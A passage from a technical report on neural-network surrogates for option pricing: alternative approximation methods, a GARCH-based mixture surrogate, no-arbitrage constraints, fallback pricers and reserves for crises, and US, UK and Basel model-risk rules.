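Antonov and Piterbarg have also developed two methods that replace the network. Generalised stochastic sampling represents the price as a combination of bell-shaped functions placed at random points in the input space. The functional tensor train breaks a function of many inputs into functions of two inputs each.

The second method can save much storage and computation. A table of prices for ten inputs with ten values each has ten billion entries. If the pricing function splits into one product of nine two-input functions, nine tables with 100 entries each are enough. Most pricing functions need a sum of such products, so the saving is smaller in practice.

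In the Risk.net podcast *Piterbarg and Antonov on alternatives to neural networks*, Antonov says the first method is more precise than a network when the function is fairly smooth. Piterbarg says the approach beats networks "hands down" for a certain class of important problems. These are the inventors' own assessments, and Piterbarg says it is too early to know how widely banks will adopt the methods.

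Both methods still need data from the crisis region. A sum of bell-shaped functions falls towards zero far from their centres, so on its own it would price an option at almost nothing at extreme volatilities. Barriers and other abrupt payoffs can also make a price less smooth, which weakens the main argument for the first method. However, the methods may make a wide range easier to cover, and their structure is easier to inspect.

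### Predicting a distribution instead of a price

Van den Berg's surrogate, published in June 2026, combines rescaled inputs with an output that respects pricing theory. It copies simulations of the GJR-GARCH model, in which the variance in each period is

σₜ² = ω + α·εₜ₋₁² + γ·εₜ₋₁²·1(εₜ₋₁ < 0) + β·σₜ₋₁²

Here ε is the shock, the unexpected part of the return. The γ term applies only after a negative shock, so negative shocks raise volatility more than positive shocks of the same size. The constants ω, α, γ and β determine how variance responds to shocks and how fast it returns to its long-run level.

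The network's inputs are dimensionless, meaning they do not depend on the units or the overall level of volatility. Van den Berg divides returns by the long-run volatility, so the network receives the starting variance only as a multiple of the long-run variance. A market whose current and long-run volatility are both 80% gives a multiple of 1, as does a calm market where both are 15%. The software restores the correct volatility level after the network has run.

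A crisis can still fall outside the training range if volatility starts too high relative to its long-run level or falls too slowly. The starting variance ranges from 1/30 to 30 times the long-run variance, so with a long-run volatility of 20%, the starting volatility can be at most 110%. Persistence, the share of a variance shock that remains after one period, stays below 0.95. If each period is a trading day, the average volatility over three months can then be at most about 63%, so a market that averages 80% over three months and 20% in the long run would be outside the range. GARCH models fitted to daily index returns often have a persistence above 0.95, so this limit can matter in calm markets too.

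The network predicts the distribution of the return at maturity as a mixture of up to 128 normal distributions. A version of the Black–Scholes formula gives a price for each normal distribution, and the option price is the weighted average of these prices. Suppose one distribution has a weight of 90% and a total volatility of 0.2, and the other has a weight of 10% and a total volatility of 0.6. If both are centred on a forward price of $100, the at-the-money call costs 0.9 × 7.97 + 0.1 × 23.58 = $9.53.

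Training compares the predicted and simulated probabilities that the return falls below each of 512 levels. The simulated probabilities are themselves noisy. If the true probability is q, an estimate from N paths has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/N). The average of q(1 − q) for q between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so the typical noise is

√(1/(6N))

Van den Berg calls this the noise floor. With ten million paths it is 0.000129, whatever the shape of the distribution. He splits the squared test error into the squared floor and three other terms:

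| Source of error | Cause | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Too few simulated paths | Floor of 0.000129 |
| Capacity | Network too small or too simple | Little gain beyond about 200,000 weights |
| Coverage | Too few parameter combinations | 5.5 times the floor with 1,000 combinations, 1.07 times with 131,000 |
| Optimiser | Training steps still too large at the end | 4.5 times the floor with constant large steps, 1.11 to 1.16 times with shrinking ones |

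The builder can use this split to decide what to change. A network that is too small needs to be enlarged rather than given more training examples, but enlarging it does not help when the simulated probabilities are too noisy.

The best network had an average test error of 1.07 times the floor. Errors were largest near the limit for persistence, where the average rose to about 1.7 times the floor and the 99th percentile to about four to six times. For an option that pays $100 if the share ends above the strike price, an error of six times the floor is about 8 cents before discounting.

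A network's total error can be close to the noise floor while its own error is still not negligible. Van den Berg adjusts the simulated returns to have the correct mean, which removes part of the noise and lowers the floor. His error is about 1.45 times this lower floor. If noise and network error are independent, the network's own error is about 0.0001, roughly the same size as the remaining noise.

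The fit is weakest below about the 0.5th percentile and above the 99.5th, because normal distributions have thinner tails than the model. The errors in probability there are small, but they could cause large percentage errors in the price of a cheap put. For a fixed strike, these errors may matter more in calm markets, where a low strike lies further into the tail. The three-month put with a strike of 80 has about a 0.2% chance of paying out at 15% volatility, but a 36% chance at 80% volatility.

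All four error terms cover only the sampled region, and van den Berg does not certify the network's accuracy outside it. He tests the network against prices from the GJR-GARCH model rather than market prices, and only for European options. Producing the training data took several days on rented GPU servers. The smaller of his two recommended networks then prices 128 options in about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 48 seconds for an equally accurate simulation.

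### No-arbitrage constraints in training

A builder can also enforce the static-arbitrage conditions on a network that outputs prices directly. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss wherever the network violates a condition, while a hard constraint restricts the network's design so that it cannot violate one.

In *Deep learning calibration of option pricing models*, Andrey Itkin tested soft no-arbitrage constraints on a Black–Scholes surrogate. Violating a constraint by an amount x added λx⁴ to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 100, his measure of total arbitrage on the training examples fell from about one million to 25, but the mean squared pricing error rose by about three-quarters, and the prices of deep in-the-money calls moved away from the correct values. Violations also fell sharply on held-out examples, though Itkin notes that the method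 does not guarantee arbitrage-free prices there.

In *Deep Local Volatility* (2020), Chataigner, Crépey and Dixon compared both kinds of constraint on puts on the German DAX index from August 2001. They trained on about 200 market prices and tested against prices from an older calibration method fitted to the same market. The hard constraints required non-negative weights and separate first-layer units for strike and maturity. The table shows results for 8 August, when the index was about 5,615.

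| Network | Test RMSE, index points | Arbitrage violations |
|---|---|---|
| Split inputs, hard constraints | 28.9 | 0 of 360 |
| Split inputs, soft constraints | 4.1 | 2 of 360 |
| Ordinary, soft constraints | 3.5 | 0 of 360 |
| Ordinary, no constraints | 3.8 | 44 of 360 |

The network with hard constraints never allowed arbitrage between its own prices, but its error was about eight times that of the ordinary network with soft constraints. The restrictions left it too inflexible to match the market. Van den Berg's design keeps most of the flexibility that these restrictions remove, because a mixture of normal distributions can closely approximate any smooth distribution while still ruling out butterfly arbitrage.

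The static-arbitrage conditions are more useful when market quotes are available. Suppose a $100 share has a volatility of 80%, and the bank needs the price of the three-month put with a strike of 80. Without quotes for other strikes, the conditions allow any price from $0 to $80. A quote of $15.85 for the 100-strike put lowers the maximum to $12.68. A second quote, $10.57 for the 90-strike put, narrows the range to $5.29 to $9.40, which contains the correct price of $6.39 and excludes the tangent network's $3.35.

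Soft constraints are also weak outside the training range because, as Chataigner and colleagues point out, the penalties control the network's slopes and curvature only at the training points. A builder can add penalty points at higher volatilities, since checking for arbitrage does not require knowing the correct price. This could remove the butterfly violations that the tangent network produced at 80% volatility, but the prices could still be far too low.

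Some penalties also include assumptions about normal markets. Chataigner and colleagues added one that kept local volatility, the volatility the model assigns to each future date and index level, between 5% and 40%. When they simulated the market with the resulting local volatilities and repriced the options for 8 August, the RMSE was 7.4 index points, down from 50.8 without the penalty, compared with 5.6 for the older calibration method. In a market at 80% volatility, a 40% ceiling would push the network away from the correct prices, so the builder would have to raise it before using the penalty for a crisis.

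## Limiting use and switching to a slower pricer

A wider training range moves the point at which a network becomes unreliable, but such a point always exists. A bank has to decide in advance how it will price contracts beyond it, because nobody has time to build and test an alternative on the first morning of a crisis. The decision has five steps:

1. Write down the approved input region and the largest acceptable error.
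2. Choose the event that triggers a switch.
3. Send the affected contracts to a fallback, the method that prices them in place of the network.
4. Hold a valuation reserve where no fallback is fast enough.
5. Set the conditions for returning to the network or retraining it.

### The approved region and the error tolerance

The approved region is the set of inputs and contract types for which the bank allows the network's prices to be used. The training range is the obvious starting point, and Sester and Xu use it as the operating domain of their bond-pricing network. A bank should usually set narrower limits, because errors often grow before inputs reach the edge of the training range. It also needs limits on combinations of inputs, because inputs that are each within range can together describe a market unlike any in the training data.

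A bank can use its error tolerance and the results of the controlled test to set a volatility limit for each type of contract. Suppose the tolerance is 5%. The tangent network from the earlier example, trained on volatilities of 10% to 30%, exceeds it for the 80-strike put once volatility passes about 34%. For the at-the-money call, the network's error is only 2% at a volatility of 150%. A single limit for both contracts would either allow puts with errors above the tolerance or exclude calls with errors below it. The bank should still be slow to approve a contract outside the training range after one good test, because the same design trained with another random seed could have a different slope there.

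A percentage tolerance is too strict for very cheap options. The same put costs 4 cents at a volatility of 20%, so a 5% tolerance allows an error of only a fifth of a cent. A more practical rule allows an error of up to 5% of the price or a fixed amount, such as half the usual bid-ask spread, whichever is larger. Delta and vega need their own tolerances.

### Choosing the trigger

The range check is the best automatic trigger because it is fast enough to run before every valuation. Spot checks can be a second trigger. If they show errors above the tolerance for one type of contract, the bank switches all contracts of that type to the slower pricer, even those with inputs inside the approved region.

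CME Clearing published a plan for switching pricing models before oil prices turned negative in April 2020, a rare public example of such a rule. Its fallback was the Bachelier model, which was already in use for many spread options. But the May oil contract settled at $18.27 on Friday 17 April and below zero on Monday 20 April, without ever settling in the $8 to $11 range that could trigger a switch. CME Clearing announced the switch on 21 April and made it at the end of trading the next day.

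A two-day delay can work for a clearing house that calculates margins at the end of the day. A desk that quotes prices all day needs a switch that takes effect immediately, without a committee meeting. The switch should trigger at any value beyond the limit, however far the market jumps.

A bank should switch related contracts to the slower pricer together. Suppose volatility is 80% and a client wants to buy the 90-strike put and sell the 80-strike put. The correct prices are $10.57 and $6.39, so the pair is worth $4.18. If the bank sends only the 80-strike put to the reference pricer and uses the tangent network's price of $9.39 for the other, it values the pair at $3.00, 28% too low. Switching all options on the same share avoids this mismatch but sends more contracts to the slower method.

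### Comparing the fallbacks

| Fallback | Speed | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pricer | Slow | Its model still fits the market | Most of the book needs it at once |
| Simpler formula | Almost instant | The payoff is simple | The contract has features the formula ignores |
| Last trusted price plus sensitivities | Almost instant | The market has moved little since that price | Volatility has jumped |
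| No quote | Instant | A client asks for a new trade | The bank already holds the contract |

Switching to the reference pricer is the only fallback that completely removes the network's error, F(x) − R(x). It leaves the reference pricer's own error unchanged, so it would not have helped when oil prices turned negative.

A simpler formula can misprice an option and still be more accurate than the network. Suppose the implied volatility is 80% at the money but 90% for the 80-strike put, so the put's correct price is $7.91. The Black–Scholes formula with the at-the-money volatility gives $6.39, which is 19% too low, while the tangent network gives $3.35, which is 58% too low. However, the formula can't price more complex products such as autocallables.

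The third fallback starts from an earlier reliable price P₀ and adjusts it for market moves since then:

P ≈ P₀ + delta·ΔS + ½·gamma·(ΔS)² + vega·Δσ

Here ΔS and Δσ are the changes in the share price and volatility. If the last trusted price of the 80-strike put dates from when volatility was 30%, and the share price has not moved since, the estimate at 80% volatility is 0.40 + 5.88 × 0.5, or about $3.35. The tangent network gives the same price because both methods extend the same straight line. Adding a term for the curvature in volatility raises the estimate to $8.76, which is 37% too high.

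The method works well for small market moves. If the bank ran the reference pricer when volatility was 75% and got $5.65, the estimate at 80% is within one cent of the correct price. A desk can therefore run the reference pricer at intervals and use sensitivities in between, provided each full run finishes before the market has moved far. The sensitivities must come from the reference pricer, since the network's would repeat its error.

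A bank that refuses to quote loses business but avoids new trades at bad prices. Refusing doesn't help with contracts already on its books, which it still has to value, hedge and post collateral for.

### Why capacity runs out in a crisis

*Surface-Driven Stochastic Volatility for Commodity Options* compares how long three methods took to price the same 15 options. Simulation took 0.9518 seconds per option, an equation solver 0.8268 seconds, and the trained network 0.000188 seconds. At these speeds, pricing a book of 100,000 options would take about 26 hours by simulation, 23 hours with the solver and 19 seconds with the network.

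The next table shows how many machines a bank would need to finish in 15 minutes, if each is as fast as the one in the study and the work divides evenly. Computing delta and vega takes two extra simulations per option, one with a slightly different underlying price and one with a slightly different volatility.

| Task | Time on one machine | Machines for 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 prices by network | 19 seconds | 1 |
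| 20,000 prices by simulation | 5.3 hours | 22 |
| 100,000 prices by simulation | 26 hours | 106 |
| 100,000 prices, deltas and vegas by simulation | 79 hours | 318 |

These figures come from one implementation and a very small sample, so another bank's times could differ greatly. Some reference methods are much slower. The equation solver that Sester and Xu used as a benchmark took 54 seconds to 12 minutes per bond, so it could check a few prices but not replace the network.

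A bank that plans for average demand will have far too few machines in a crisis. Suppose that on 245 days of the year, 0.5% of the 100,000 options are outside the approved region because of unusual strikes or maturities. Simulating those 500 options takes eight minutes on one machine. On the other five days, a shock to the whole market pushes 60% of the options outside, and the simulation takes 16 hours. Average demand is about 1,700 options a day, but each crisis day requires 35 times that capacity.

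A slower pricer's results are also out of date by the time it finishes. A 26-hour run started at the peak of the August 2024 volatility spike would have ended the next day, long after volatility had fallen back.

The bank can get the most important prices sooner by ranking contracts. It can reasonably rank them by the size of its net position multiplied by the error that the controlled test found for that type of contract. Suppose 20,000 of the options are low-strike puts with an average error of $3, and the other 80,000 have an average error of 10 cents. If all positions are the same size, repricing the puts first removes 88% of the total error in a fifth of the time. Contracts that the bank is about to trade, and those on which a collateral payment is due, should be repriced before all others.

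Simulating fewer paths also shortens the run. In the study, the simulated price of the 90-day at-the-money option had a standard error of 0.34% of the price. Using a sixteenth of the paths would raise this to about 1.4% but cut the run for the whole book from 26 hours to less than two. A 1.4% error is small next to the 48% error the simulation is meant to correct. The bank can then add paths for the largest positions.

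Even with these savings, the bank has to reserve machines in advance. It can use them for research or overnight reports in calm markets, as long as it can interrupt that work immediately. It is less safe to rely on machines that normally run stress tests or counterparty-risk calculations, because demand for those results also rises in a crisis. The bank can measure how long the switch takes by sending the whole book to the fallback on a quiet day.

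### Valuation reserves

A valuation reserve is an amount a bank subtracts from the reported value of its positions to allow for possible pricing errors. It is useful for contracts that do not yet have a reference price.

A bank can use the controlled test to set the size of its reserve. Suppose repeated tests with different seeds showed that the network prices the 80-strike put 40% to 55% too low at a volatility of 80%. If the network now gives $3.35, the correct price is probably between 3.35 / 0.60 = $5.58 and 3.35 / 0.45 = $7.44. A bank that has sold 1,000 of these puts would cautiously reserve 1,000 × (7.44 − 3.35), or about $4,090. With a correct price of $6.39, the actual error is $3,040. A bank that had bought the puts would need no reserve for this error, because the network undervalues them.

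The reserve corrects the accounts, but the desk can go on selling puts at $3.35 unless it adds the same margin to its quotes. The desk's delta and vega are also still wrong, and so are the hedges based on them.

### Returning to the network

If the desk switches to the fallback when volatility rises above 34% and switches back as soon as it drops below that level, it may change methods several times a day. Each change moves the reported value of the book even when market prices haven't changed. Setting a lower limit for returning to the neural model prevents this. The bank might require volatility to stay below 30% for five trading days in a row, followed by a round of spot checks without large errors.

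CME Clearing gave one day's notice of its switch to the Bachelier model but 18 days' notice of the switch back, which it announced on 13 August 2020. A bank can also return to its neural model without hurrying, because by then the slower pricer is working and fewer contracts need it.

### Retraining during a crisis

If volatility stays high for weeks, the bank may want to retrain the network on crisis inputs. Retraining a surrogate requires new reference prices, and producing them leaves less computing time for the fallback pricer.

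Retraining time depends on the number of examples. Sester and Xu needed a day or more to simulate 600,000 prices for each of their networks, and another seven and a half hours to compare designs. The commodity-option network needed only 8,640 examples. If each took as long as the timed options, producing them would take 2.3 hours on one machine, less than a tenth of the time needed to simulate a book of 100,000 options once. Retraining is clearly worthwhile in that case, but less clearly so when it requires 600,000 simulations, which would be enough to reprice the same book six times.

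Training a network on market prices requires waiting for enough reliable quotes. Quotes from a single day share nearly the same level of volatility, so they provide little information about how prices will change if volatility rises further.

Validation is the step a hurried bank is most likely to shorten. The commodity-option study held out 15% of its examples, or 1,296, for testing. Such a test shows whether the network has learned the new examples, but the bank also needs results for each contract type, for delta and vega, and for volatilities above the new limit. Without them, the bank knows less about the new network's errors than it did about the old one's.

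Retraining can also make the network inaccurate in calm markets. Suppose the bank retrains only on volatilities of 60% to 100%, and the new network extrapolates below 60% along its tangent at that point. When volatility falls back to 20%, the network prices the 80-strike put at −$1.82, while the correct price is $0.04. The commodity-option study avoided this problem by taking equal numbers of examples from the full sample, the Covid period and a drought. A bank short of time can instead keep the old network for the inputs it was approved for and use the new one only for crisis inputs.

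### Official rules on model risk

**United States.** From 2011 until April 2026, the main text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two regulators told banks to test models in scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations" and to try extreme inputs to find each model's limits.

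The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced that text on 17 April 2026. It covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, including pricing networks. Its passage on testing mentions new data and later time periods but no longer mentions extreme inputs. The Federal Reserve warns against using a model beyond its intended purpose but doesn't directly address use outside the training range. A crisis can push inputs outside that range without changing the network's purpose.

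The guidance recommends monitoring whether a model still works as market conditions change. How soon a bank would notice a failing network depends on how often it checks. The guidance also allows for urgent cases in which a bank must use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. A network retrained during a crisis would be such a case.

The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI models.

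**United Kingdom.** *SS1/23* (2023) sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects of UK banks with permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. It took effect on 17 May 2024. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) show that the April 2026 amendment only removed or changed wording about when banks have to comply.

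The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* defines a model's "operating boundaries" as the range of the data behind its parameters, including how the inputs varied together. Under these principles, a bank should assume that using a model outside these boundaries, for example in stressed markets, increases the risk of error. By this definition, an unusual combination of inputs can be outside the boundaries even if each input is within its own range.

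The PRA expects banks to record a model's boundaries, test a range of inputs to find where its performance becomes unacceptable, and set a tolerance for errors. When a model exceeds its error limits, the bank should consider restricting its use or using another model. If the bank adjusts the model's output, it should report results with and without the adjustment and decide when to remove it. Frequent adjustments for the same weakness may mean that the model needs rebuilding.

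A bank that followed these principles could find the problem before a crisis. But the PRA sets no numerical limits, doesn't forbid extrapolation and doesn't specify how fast an alternative model must be. Since 16 April 2026, under the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), the same banks should also apply these principles when assessing their stress-test models, which are especially likely to receive extreme inputs.

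The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out two tests for banks that use their own models to calculate capital for trading losses. Neither test checks whether a model's inputs are inside its training range. The committee's standards apply in a country only once that country adopts them, and the UK will not apply the internal models approach until 1 January 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026).

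The profit and loss attribution test compares the daily profit or loss that the risk model calculates with the figure that the desk's own pricing system gives for the same unchanged positions. A desk is in the green zone if, over the latest 250 trading days, the rank correlation between the two figures is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12, the desk is in the red zone and has to use a standard capital formula instead of its own model.

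The test could reveal a bad network if the risk system uses the network and the desk uses the reference pricer, but it reacts slowly. Each day makes up 0.004 of the distribution, so if the two figures agree on all other days, it takes at least 23 bad days to push the gap between the two distributions above 0.09. Suppose the network shows only half the true loss on each of 20 crisis days, and these are still the desk's 20 largest losses, in the same order. The rank correlation is then perfect and the gap is at most 0.08, so the desk stays in the green zone. Banks also update the results only once a quarter, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

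The desk's figure has to come from the same pricing models as its reported profits. If the desk and the risk system both use the network, both figures would contain the same error, and the test may not detect it.

The second test, backtesting, counts the days when losses exceed a level that, according to the risk model, they should exceed on only 1% of days. An accurate model should average 2.5 of these exceptions in 250 days. For the bank as a whole, capital requirements start to rise at five exceptions, and ten or more put it in the red zone. A single desk with more than 12 exceptions has to use the standard formula.

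Backtesting can reveal a network that understates possible losses, but only after the bank has suffered them. An accurate risk model can also produce many exceptions when a calm market suddenly becomes volatile, so the number of exceptions doesn't show whether the network is causing them. The Basel Committee allows for this. In very rare cases of market-wide stress, supervisors may let desks keep using their models if the desks update them quickly.

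If the network also produces the desk's reported prices, the loss may not appear until the bank corrects those prices. Valuation adjustments for market risk count towards the actual profit or loss used in backtesting, and the bank is not allowed to spread an adjustment over several days if it calculates that adjustment less often than daily. A large reserve for the network's errors could therefore cause a backtesting exception on the day the bank records it, perhaps weeks after the trades.
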